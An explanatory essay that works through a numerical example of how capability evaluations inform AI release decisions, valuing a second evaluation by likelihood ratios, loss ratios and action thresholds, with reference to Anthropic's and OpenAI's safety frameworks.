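# When a Second Capability Evaluation Adds Nothing to a Release Decision

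## Capability evaluations as evidence for a release decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause severe harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into a defended computer network. AI developers run these evaluations before releasing a new model. The results inform the release decision, which is whether to hold the model back, release it with added safeguards (such as filters on dangerous requests or access for vetted users only), or release it without them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that companies and governments rely partly on such evaluations for high-stakes release decisions. It also reports that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices real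 help toward a biological weapon.

Developers usually run several evaluations for the same danger. For the biological risks of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's system card (a developer's published report of a model's test results) covers expert red teaming, two trials with human participants and a set of automated evaluations, and lists external testing separately. Each evaluation takes staff, money and time before a launch, so it matters what another one adds to the decision.

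### What developers run, and why they run more than one

The cheapest method is the automated assessment, in which the model answers questions or carries out tasks with little human oversight. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) gives two examples from biology. LAB-Bench uses more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions to test research skills such as interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences. SecureBio's virology test has 322 questions, which PhD-level virologists wrote to test practical laboratory know-how. Such tests are broad, and anyone with access can repeat them, but they capture little of the back-and-forth through which a person would misuse a model. Once most models score near the top, a test also no longer distinguishes a more dangerous model from a less dangerous one.

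In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries and try to get dangerous help from the model. They can adapt to the model's responses, unlike a fixed list of questions, but their results depend heavily on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they get and what tools the model may use. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team reports also rarely measure what the same people could have done with an ordinary web search. Even if a red team obtains a correct laboratory protocol from the model, it may therefore remain unclear how much the model added.

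Human uplift trials make that comparison by giving one group of participants access to AI and withholding it from a control group. Researchers attribute the difference in performance to the AI. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, in which novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only internet search. Because participants used models from several companies, the trial measured the effect of AI help in general, and a developer could not use it to determine how much any single model contributed. The results of uplift trials also depend on the participants, the tasks and the time allowed.

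Third parties can use these same methods, running automated tests, red-teaming the model or organizing a trial, but they often have less information than the developer's own staff. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Short deadlines and restricted access lead to false negatives, where evaluators miss a dangerous capability, and false positives, where they overestimate what the model can do.

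The reason to run several evaluations is that they differ in cost and in what they miss. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry association of AI developers, orders them roughly from cheap to expensive. A developer can begin by comparing the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model it has already judged safe. If the new model is stronger, experts identify the skills a novice would lack when trying to build a weapon, and the developer tests the model for those. If the model supplies them all, the developer can have novices act out a substantial part of the threat scenario, with and without the model. In practice, developers often run evaluations in parallel or use one to check another. Tests also become less useful over time, which is another reason to run several. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary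 on a later Anthropic system card, Anthropic added red teaming and uplift trials because it considered formal tests of advanced biological capability insufficient.

None of this shows that a further evaluation is worth running. Two methods can miss different capabilities and still lead to the same release decision every time. To find out whether a further evaluation is worthwhile, a developer has to treat its possible results as evidence and work out how each would affect the decision.

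### From a result to a probability

Suppose a developer puts the chance that a new model is dangerous at 10%. This probability, assigned before any results come in, is called the prior. The developer then runs an evaluation that returns either an alarm, which is evidence of a dangerous capability, or a clean result, which is evidence against one. The evaluation raises an alarm on 80% of dangerous models and on 10% of safe ones. These numbers are invented, and the same example will be used throughout.

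Imagine 1,000 models that all look like this one beforehand.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 90 | 170 | 47% |
| Clean result | 20 | 810 | 830 | 2.4% |
| All models | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

The last column gives the posterior, the probability of danger after the result. An alarm raises it from 10% to 47%, and a clean result lowers it to 2.4%. More than half the alarms are false, even though the evaluation flags only about one safe model in ten, because safe models are much more common than dangerous ones.

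In odds form, the same update takes one multiplication. The posterior odds of danger equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is safe. The prior odds are 1 to 9. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.10 = 8, which raises the odds to 8 to 9, or a 47% probability of danger. A clean result has a ratio of 0.20/0.90 = 2/9, which lowers the odds to 2 to 81, or 2.4%. A result with a ratio of exactly 1 would be no evidence, because it would leave the odds unchanged.

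Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at Mila, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. If "show" means "prove", Krueger is right, since no clean result in the example brings the probability to zero. But a clean result can be strong evidence. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how strong for a benchmark of 520 prompts that produces no harmful output. If a model of elevated risk would respond harmfully to 1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%, the clean result cuts the odds of elevated risk by a factor of about 14. If both rates are ten times smaller, the likelihood ratio is 0.77, which barely changes the odds. A clean result that can be strong evidence about a common kind of harm may therefore be almost no evidence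 about a rare and catastrophic one.

Alarms can also be wrong. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents an earlier formal model of this kind of testing that rules out false alarms. In that model, a test for a level of danger that the AI system has not reached always comes back negative, so testing can only underestimate the danger, and a single alarm would prove that the system has reached the level tested. The running example allows errors in both directions, in keeping with the false positives that Charnock and colleagues describe, and an alarm then leaves the developer with close to even odds that the system is dangerous.

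### What one evaluation is worth

With a posterior of 2.4%, the developer's best choice depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. The loss ratio is the loss from releasing a dangerous model divided by the loss from holding back a safe one. This example assumes a loss ratio of 19, with a loss of 1 for holding back a safe model and 0 for correct choices. To keep the arithmetic short, it also assumes that the developer can only hold or release the model.

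If the probability of danger is p, releasing has an expected loss of 19p and holding has an expected loss of 1 − p. The two are equal when p = 1/20. This is the action threshold, the probability of danger at which the best action changes. For any loss ratio r, the threshold is 1/(1 + r). Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, trace this formula to Pauker and Kassirer, who used it to decide when a disease is probable enough to justify treatment. Holding a model back corresponds to treating the patient.

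With a threshold of 5%, the developer should hold at the prior of 10%. It should still hold after an alarm, which raises the probability to 47%, but release after a clean result, which lowers it to 2.4%. The evaluation can therefore change the decision, and its value of information is the improvement in the expected outcome from seeing the result before deciding.

Without the evaluation, the developer holds back all 1,000 models. If holding back a safe model is a loss of 1 unit, the 900 safe models add up to a loss of 900 units, or 0.90 per model. With the evaluation, the developer holds back the 170 models that raise an alarm and releases the other 830. Of those held back, 90 are safe, for a loss of 90 units. Of those released, 20 are dangerous, for a loss of 20 × 19 = 380 units. The total is 470 units, or 0.47 per model, so the evaluation reduces the average loss by 0.90 − 0.47 = 0.43 units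 per model.

The developer should not run the evaluation if the loss from running it, in the same units, exceeds that figure. A perfect test would be worth 0.90 because it would remove every loss. This fairly good one is worth a little under half of that.

All of the 0.43 comes from the clean results. An alarm is stronger evidence here, since it multiplies the odds by 8 while a clean result divides them by 4.5, but it adds nothing to the value because it doesn't change the developer's existing decision to hold the model. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* includes a similar rule of thumb for clinicians, that a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence what happens to the patient.

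The loss ratio of 19 is a judgment, and others would choose differently. When the losses are hard to quantify beforehand, Nixon and colleagues suggest calculating the critical loss ratio, above which holding is the better action. At a probability p of danger, this ratio is (1 − p)/p. In the example it is 9 before the evaluation, 40.5 after a clean result and 1.125 after an alarm. The evaluation therefore has value for any loss ratio between 1.125 and 40.5, and none outside that range. A developer who thinks releasing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as holding back a safe one would hold after either result. The evaluation has no value for that developer's decision, even though a clean result lowers the probability of danger from 10% to 2.4%.

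### When there are two

The value of a second evaluation may depend on what the developer has already learned from the first, so the 0.43 does not measure it. Economists have long sorted goods into complements, which are worth more together, and substitutes, which replace each other. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) applies this distinction to information, using the example of a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, because each is probably worth less to someone who already has the other. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements, because neither predicts rain well alone, but rain is likely when the two are close together.

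Two evaluations are complements, then, if having one raises the value of the other, and substitutes if having one lowers it. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *All Substitution Is Local*, work with a single quantity that captures both cases, the interaction:

interaction = value of the second evaluation given the first − value of the second evaluation alone

The first term is an average over the possible results of the first evaluation, weighted by how likely each one is. The two evaluations are complements if the interaction is positive and substitutes if it is negative. Chen and Waggoner asked whether any nontrivial pieces of information are substitutes in every decision problem, and largely found that none are. A developer therefore cannot label two evaluations substitutes just by looking at their methods, because the same pair may behave differently for a company with a different prior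 or loss ratio. Shah and colleagues prove that substitution can occur only when some result of the first evaluation moves belief across a decision boundary, where two actions are equally good.

A second evaluation adds nothing to a release decision if none of its results could change the best action, whatever the first one showed. Two evaluations can be substitutes without meeting this condition. Suppose the second would be worth 0.4 alone and 0.1 after the first. The interaction, which is the difference between these values, is −0.3, so the two are substitutes, but the second is still worth running if it costs less than 0.1. If its value after the first were zero, it would be a substitute that adds nothing. An evaluation too weak to change the decision either alone or after the first has an interaction of zero, so it adds nothing without being a substitute. The sign of the interaction shows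 whether the first evaluation made the second more or less valuable, but whether the second is worth running depends on its remaining value and its cost.

The word "independent" also has two meanings. An independent evaluator is an organization separate from the developer. A second evaluation is statistically independent of the first if, among equally dangerous models, it is no more likely to err when the first has erred. An outside team that reruns the developer's tests with identical prompts and scoring, one of the practices in the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), is organizationally independent but may repeat the developer's errors. A team that uses its own methods has a better chance of avoiding them.

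In June 2026 Anthropic reported that outside testing by METR, a research nonprofit, was consistent with the company's own conclusion about how far one of its models could automate AI research. A second evaluation like this may help a release decision a great deal or not at all, and the agreement alone doesn't show which. Once a developer has planned or run a first evaluation, the value of a second depends on whether any result could still change what the developer should do, and on how much waiting for that result would improve the expected outcome.

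## Setting out the decision: actions, losses and thresholds

Before a developer can tell whether a result would change its choice, someone has to write down the options and the findings that would move the developer from one to another. The safety frameworks that AI developers publish partly do this by describing capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk, and the safeguards planned for a model that reaches them. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and according to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with such a framework.

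### What a threshold triggers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on December 2. OpenAI was still applying its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in September 2026. Each company sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the developer then does |
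|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Keeps its existing protections, including filters on dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users and security controls |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | Extends protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and shares proposals for detection and response with policymakers |
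| OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Puts safeguards against misuse in place before external release, and tightens security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the full production cycle without human intervention | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

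Only the last row stops work on a model. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that language in version 3.0, in February 2026. As Williams and Freund explain, it argued that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less responsible competitors. It now commits to delay only in a few situations, such as when it has a clear lead in building a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in others. Anthropic explains in periodic Risk Reports whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks.

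A biology evaluation at Anthropic therefore mainly affects which safeguards a model gets. An analyst who assumed the choice was whether to release the model would be valuing the evaluation for a decision it is unlikely to affect.

At each company, a few people make that decision. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and the release plans that follow from it. Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

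### The burden of proof as a threshold

As written, OpenAI's framework places the burden on showing danger, since safeguards become mandatory when the company determines that a model has crossed a threshold. In practice, OpenAI has acted before making that determination. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model then in development, and had therefore tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. About three weeks later, after more evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold.

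Anthropic explicitly took on the burden of ruling out danger in October 2024, when its policy replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold. Version 3.4 of the policy no longer contains that requirement. Anthropic's Risk Reports must now discuss whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, and the policy recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophic misuse significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself for non-novel weapons but does not guarantee it.

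Neither burden sets an exact action threshold, but each implies a range. A decision-maker who will release a model only when at least 95% confident that it is safe has a threshold of 5%, which corresponds to the loss ratio of 19 in the running example. Someone who holds a model back only when danger is more likely than not has a threshold of 50% and a loss ratio of 1. Requiring 90% confidence of danger before holding a model back implies a ratio of one ninth, which treats a needless delay as nine times as bad as releasing a dangerous model. A developer that demands proof of danger is committed to a ratio like this, which few people would defend for biological weapons.

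The burden also determines what an evaluation is worth. A developer with a 50% threshold would release the model in the example even after an alarm, because the probability of danger would then be 47%. The evaluation therefore has no value for that developer, although it is worth 0.43 at a 5% threshold.

### Adding safeguards as a third choice

The example has so far allowed only two actions, while the frameworks mostly concern a third, release with safeguards. Adding it requires two more losses, because safeguards cost something when the model is safe and leave some risk when it is dangerous. Suppose a safeguarded release has a loss of 0.2 if the model is safe and 3.2 if it is dangerous, compared with 0 and 19 for a release without safeguards. At a probability p of danger, the three expected losses are:

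- release without safeguards: 19p
- release with safeguards: 0.2(1 − p) + 3.2p
- hold: 1 − p

The first two are equal at p = 1.25%, and the last two at p = 20%. The developer should therefore release without safeguards when p is below 1.25%, add safeguards when it is between these thresholds, and hold the model back when it is above 20%.

At the prior of 10%, the best action is now to release with safeguards. That is still the best action if a clean result lowers the probability to 2.4%, but if an alarm raises it to 47%, the developer should hold. All the value of the evaluation now comes from alarms, rather than from clean results as it did with only two actions.

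The evaluation also has less value when safeguards are available, because they already remove much of the loss it would otherwise prevent. Releasing all 1,000 models with safeguards would mean a loss of 900 × 0.2 + 100 × 3.2 = 500 units. With the evaluation, the developer holds back the 170 models that raise an alarm, 90 of which are safe, and releases the rest with safeguards. The loss is then 90 + 810 × 0.2 + 20 × 3.2 = 316 units, so the evaluation reduces the loss by 184 units, or about 0.18 per model. A developer that left safeguards off its list of actions would overestimate the evaluation's value and would hope for clean results, even though these no longer change the decision.

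### Finding a loss ratio

Neither company's framework gives a loss ratio. OpenAI comes closest by defining severe harm as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. That gives the size of the harm, but a dangerous model may be released without anyone using it to cause such harm. The loss from releasing it therefore depends on how much the release raises the probability of that harm, and the ratio also depends on the loss from holding back a safe model.

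The loss ratio can be built from these parts, but it is sensitive to the estimates used. Suppose releasing a dangerous model adds one percentage point to the chance of a $200 billion harm, for an expected loss of $2 billion. If holding back a safe model costs $100 million, the loss ratio is 20 and the action threshold is just under 5%. If holding it back costs $1 billion, the ratio is 2 and the threshold is 33%.

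The losses from delaying or restricting a release are hard to measure even afterward. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training, an indefinite hold on the company's largest planned run, and new monitoring estimated to use about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. OpenAI did not put a dollar figure on these losses, which come from safer development as well as delayed release. Outsiders also bear some of the losses. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix security flaws.

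It is usually easier to ask the person who makes the final decision for the action threshold directly, as the chance of danger that would leave them indifferent between releasing the model and holding it back. An answer of t implies a loss ratio of (1 − t)/t. Most people have poor intuitions about small probabilities, so it helps to start from extremes, such as 50% and one in 100,000, and work inward. The decision-maker can then check the answer against the loss ratio it implies. An answer of 5% implies they would hold back 19 safe models to stop one dangerous one, and if that seems wrong to them, they should revise the 5%.

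The decision-maker should set the threshold before seeing the evaluation results. Otherwise, a decision-maker who wants to release the model can choose a threshold just above the resulting probability.

Many people will only be able to give a range. Suppose a chief executive gives a range of 2% to 10%, which means a loss ratio between 49 and 9. The table shows what the evaluation in the running example is worth at several thresholds when the only actions are holding and releasing.

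| Action threshold | Loss ratio | Best action before testing | Value of the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | Release | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | Release | 0.23 |
| 10% | 9 | Either | 0.63 |
| 5% | 19 | Hold | 0.43 |
| 3% | 32 | Hold | 0.16 |
| 2% | 49 | Hold | 0 |

The evaluation's value is highest when the threshold equals the prior, because the two actions are then equally good and even weak evidence can make one better than the other. The value falls to zero when the threshold is so strict that a clean result no longer justifies release. To learn whether the evaluation could matter, the chief executive only needs to decide whether the threshold is above or below 2.4%, the probability of danger after a clean result.

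The threshold also depends on whose losses count. A company bears much of the loss from a delay, while the public would bear most of the harm from a biological attack. A chief executive who counts only the company's losses will therefore name a higher threshold than a regulator would. Similar incentives affect whether a company admits that a model is dangerous. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because the old version gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a capability threshold, which would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

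### Fixed tests or overall judgment

A loss ratio gives the probability at which the action should change. The developer must also know which evaluation results would produce that probability, and current frameworks leave this largely to judgment.

OpenAI first runs automated evaluations, and for each it has chosen in advance a score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. It then uses "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including these scores, to determine whether the model has reached the threshold. If the Safety Advisory Group needs more evidence, it can request a "deep dive," such as expert red teaming or a laboratory study. This is a rule for when to run a second evaluation, but the framework does not specify which findings would lead to which recommendation. An outsider therefore cannot work out whether a further result could have changed the decision, and the group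 itself may not know until it sees the result. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the document, similarly criticizes it for leaving very unclear what level of assurance would be enough for safeguards against misuse.

Vague thresholds are a separate problem because more testing may not settle disagreements about what they mean. Anthropic tried to define its threshold for automated AI research exactly. One way to meet it is for AI progress to run at twice its earlier pace, plausibly in large part because AI is automating the research. Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026 and acknowledged that it had "proven difficult to operationalize."

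METR, the outside evaluator, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR calculated from the figures in Anthropic's private report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97 (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July. On November 10 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, so a test of a current model could do little to overturn it.

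There is still a good case for judgment. When Anthropic gave up prespecified tests in 2024, it argued that they could miss new risks or set off safeguards too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. By 2026 it had a further reason. It wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. A fixed pass mark on the quick tests would have given a definite answer that the evidence did not support.

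A developer can accept these objections to fixing the tests and still fix the action threshold. It could let experts weigh all the evidence as they think best, ask them for a probability of danger, and commit in advance to what it will do at each level of probability. Before a deep dive, it could write down a few possible findings and the action each would lead to. If every listed finding leads to the same action, the deep dive adds nothing to that decision. Experts could still shade their probabilities toward the answer their employer wants, but reviewers would have a stated number to challenge.

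### When a model is already over a threshold

Developers can also avoid an uncertain determination by acting as though a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) did this for the AI research threshold it used before version 3.0. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective. A crossing would have required Anthropic to analyze the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 without relying on the determination.

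Once a developer has taken the action that a threshold would trigger, further evidence about that threshold can matter only if the developer might reverse that action, and often it will not. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against non-novel weapons. OpenAI applies its framework to a new release when the model might plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report covers. OpenAI also expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next, which reduces the loss from keeping them. In the three-action example, if the loss from keeping safeguards on a safe model fell from 0.2 to 0.05, the developer should drop them only if the probability of danger were below about 0.3%. That probability is still 2.4% after a clean result, so the developer should keep them.

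Only the next threshold is still open, and the developer has to set out the decision again for it. "Dangerous" might now mean able to help an expert team create a new weapon, where before it meant able to help a novice make a known one. The prior and the losses will be different. The old evaluation may be useless for the new threshold, even if it was a good guide to the old one. If every model past the lower threshold gets nearly full marks, a high score is about equally likely whether or not the model has passed the higher one, so it gives the developer almost no evidence either way.

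## Calculating what a second evaluation adds

Once a developer has listed its possible actions and their losses, it can value a second evaluation much as it valued the first, using pairs of results instead of single ones. Suppose the developer in the running example plans two statistically independent evaluations, each of which raises an alarm on 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones.

The first evaluation flags 80 of the 100 dangerous models in every 1,000, and the second flags 80% of those 80, or 64. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

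| First result | Second result | Dangerous | Safe | Total | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | 64 | 9 | 73 | 88% |
| Alarm | Clean | 16 | 81 | 97 | 16.5% |
| Clean | Alarm | 16 | 81 | 97 | 16.5% |
| Clean | Clean | 4 | 729 | 733 | 0.55% |

A split result raises the probability of danger from 10% to 16.5%, whichever evaluation gave the alarm. The probability rises because an alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 8, while a clean result divides them by only 4.5.

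These counts assume that the two evaluations are independent. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a medical primer, explains that researchers can check independence by measuring the second test's accuracy separately among patients who tested positive on the first test and those who tested negative, then seeing whether the figures match. According to the primer, they seldom do. If two evaluations share errors, the counts change but the procedure stays the same.

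### The procedure

To find out what the second evaluation adds, the developer takes four steps:

1. List every pair of results, with the number of dangerous and safe models that would produce it.
2. Calculate the probability of danger after each pair.
3. Find the best action for each pair and add up the losses, which gives the value of running both evaluations.
4. Subtract the value of the first evaluation alone.

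In the third step, the developer picks whichever of the two actions has the smaller loss for each row of the table. The loss from holding is the number of safe models, and the loss from releasing is the number of dangerous models times the loss ratio.

At a loss ratio of 19, the action threshold is 5%, so the developer should release the model after two clean results and hold it otherwise. Under this rule, it holds back 9 + 81 + 81 = 171 safe models, for a loss of 171 units, and releases 4 dangerous ones, for a loss of 4 × 19 = 76. The total loss is 247 units, compared with 900 without any evaluation, so the two evaluations together reduce the loss by 653 units, or 0.653 per model. The first evaluation alone reduces it by 0.43 per model, so the second adds 0.223.

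The second evaluation has the same error rates, so it would also be worth 0.43 alone. The interaction is 0.223 − 0.43 = −0.207, so the two evaluations are substitutes. If holding back a safe model costs $100 million, the developer should still be willing to pay up to about $22 million for the second evaluation.

All of the 0.223 comes from models that pass the first evaluation, because the developer holds any model that fails it, whatever the second result is. With only the first evaluation, the developer would release the 830 models that pass, 20 of them dangerous, for a loss of 380 units. The second evaluation flags 16 of those 20, along with 81 safe models. This reduces the loss to 157 units, with 81 from holding the safe models and 76 from releasing the four remaining dangerous ones.

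A developer can find an upper limit on the value of a second evaluation before doing any of this. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* uses the value of perfect information as the limit on what any new study could be worth. In the example, the loss remaining after the first evaluation is 0.47 per model, so even a perfect second evaluation could add at most that much.

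### The test for adding nothing

Often the developer only needs to know whether a second evaluation adds anything. It adds nothing if and only if, for each result of the first evaluation, there is one action that is best whatever the result of the second.

De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove the underlying theorem for a single source of information, which has no value exactly when some action that was best beforehand is still best after every possible result. A decision-maker who would take that action regardless can ignore the result and lose nothing. Conversely, if some result makes another action strictly better, switching after that result improves the expected outcome.

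For a second evaluation, the developer applies this result once for each possible outcome of the first, using the probability of danger given that outcome. The second evaluation adds nothing on average only if it adds nothing in every case. Chen and Waggoner show that more information never worsens the expected outcome of a decision, so a gain in one case cannot be offset by a loss in another.

At a loss ratio of 300, the action threshold is 1/301, or about 0.33%. Even after two clean results, the probability of danger is 0.55%, which is above the threshold, so the developer should hold the model in every row of the table. Releasing the 733 models with two clean results would lose 4 × 300 = 1,200 units, while holding them would lose 729. The second evaluation adds nothing to this decision, although a second clean result would cut the probability of danger from 2.4% to 0.55%.

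A second test can add nothing even when the best action depends on the first result. *DECIDE-Lab*, a framework for choosing laboratory tests, includes an example with two blood tests, procalcitonin and lactate. After a positive procalcitonin result, the probability of disease is 61%. A lactate test would raise it to 75% or lower it to 52%, and the doctor should treat the patient either way. After a negative procalcitonin result, the probability is 11%. Lactate would raise it to 19% or lower it to 8%, and the doctor should not treat the patient either way.

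If lactate is measured first, procalcitonin is worth its cost whatever the lactate result. An evaluation that adds nothing to one plan can therefore add a great deal to another, so a developer that has already run the weaker of two evaluations may still need the stronger one.

### Evaluations that matter only together

At a loss ratio of 49, the threshold for release is a 2% probability of danger. One clean result lowers the probability to 2.4%, which is still too high, so neither evaluation has any value alone. Two clean results lower it to 0.55%, which is low enough to justify release. With both evaluations, the developer loses 171 units on safe models held back and 4 × 49 = 196 on dangerous models released. The total loss is 367, down from 900 without them, so the pair is worth 0.533 per model. Since the first evaluation has no value alone, the second adds the full 0.533 when combined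 with it. The interaction is therefore +0.533, and the two are complements. This fits the theorem of Shah and colleagues, since the first evaluation doesn't move the probability of danger across the decision boundary.

Clinicians have a rule of thumb that a test is useful only if it could change the treatment. In this case, a developer should apply the rule to the two evaluations as a pair, because applying it to each one separately would mean rejecting both and giving up an improvement of 0.533.

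Alarms can work together in the same way. *Subjectivity of pre-test probability value* describes a doctor who will start treatment only if the probability of disease is above 90%. One positive test raises the probability to 35%, and a second raises it to 92%, so a doctor who planned to stop after one test would have no reason to run even that one.

Information does not always have diminishing returns, an observation that *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) traces to a 1984 paper by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz. If the prior lies well inside a decision region, information that barely moves it is worthless, so the first small amount may be worth less than the next. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) describes the same pattern for noisy experiments, where the total value of repeating an experiment can follow an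 S-curve that is nearly flat at first, then climbs, then levels off. The paper suggests looking for the number of repeats with the highest average value per experiment.

The adds-nothing test can reject a second evaluation that would be useful alongside a third. At a loss ratio of 300, one or two evaluations cannot change the decision, but three can. If a third evaluation has the same error rates and is independent of the others, three clean results lower the probability of danger to 0.12%, and the three evaluations together are worth 0.416 per model. A fourth raises the total to 0.542, though the average per evaluation falls from 0.139 to 0.136. A developer that could run three evaluations should therefore value all three together before rejecting the second.

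Measuring how much each evaluation reduces uncertainty would hide these differences. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. In the running example, the first evaluation reduces uncertainty about whether the model is dangerous by an average of 0.163 bits, and the second reduces it by another 0.105. These figures are the same at every loss ratio, whether the second evaluation is worth 0.533 or nothing.

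Chen and Waggoner prove that independent signals are always substitutes if the decision-maker's reward depends on uncertainty in this way, but that the result fails for a reward based on squared forecasting error. In their counterexample, the prior probability of an event is 90% and each of two signals is right 80% of the time. One signal alone does little to shift such a strong prior, but two signals against it can shift it a lot, and the second is worth about a quarter more than the first.

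### Value at each action threshold

The same two evaluations can thus be substitutes, complements or neither, depending on the loss ratio. The next table covers every action threshold, with the prior kept at 10%. The values in each row are calculated at the threshold in the second column.

| Range of thresholds | Example | Value of one evaluation alone | What the second adds | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
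| Above 88% | 90% | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| 47% to 88% | 50% | 0 | 0.055 | Complements |
| 36% to 47% | 40% | 0.030 | 0.057 | Complements |
| 16.5% to 36% | 20% | 0.230 | 0.017 | Substitutes |
| Exactly 16.5% | 16.5% | 0.315 | 0 | Substitutes |
| 3.9% to 16.5% | 5% | 0.430 | 0.223 | Substitutes |
| 2.4% to 3.9% | 3% | 0.163 | 0.436 | Complements |
| 0.55% to 2.4% | 2% | 0 | 0.533 | Complements |
| Below 0.55% | 0.33% | 0 | 0 | Neither |

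At both ends of the table, no pair of results changes the developer's initial choice. The developer holds the model back below 0.55% even after two clean results, and releases it above 88% even after two alarms.

The second evaluation also adds nothing when the threshold is exactly 16.5%, the probability of danger after a split result. Holding and releasing are then equally good after a split result, so the developer loses nothing by holding after a first alarm and releasing after a clean first result, whatever the second result is. A threshold will rarely be exactly 16.5%, but the second evaluation adds at most 0.01 at any threshold between 15% and 18%, so even a small cost could make it not worth running.

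The best way to combine the results changes at a threshold of 16.5%. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives formulas for two common rules, acting if either test is positive and acting only if both are. If the threshold is below 16.5%, the developer should hold the model when either evaluation raises an alarm, which catches 96% of dangerous models but also holds back 19% of safe ones. If the threshold is above 16.5%, it should hold the model only when both do, which catches 64% of dangerous models and holds back 1% of safe ones. At 16.5%, both rules have the same expected loss as following the first evaluation alone.

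The second evaluation adds the most, 0.567, at a threshold of 2.4%. At that threshold, a clean first result leaves the developer indifferent between holding and releasing, so the second result determines the choice.

A chief executive who can only say that the threshold is between 2% and 10% may not need to be more precise. The two evaluations are complements at the lower end of that range and substitutes at the upper end, but the second adds at least 0.063 across the whole range. If it costs less than that, the developer should run it wherever the threshold falls within the range.

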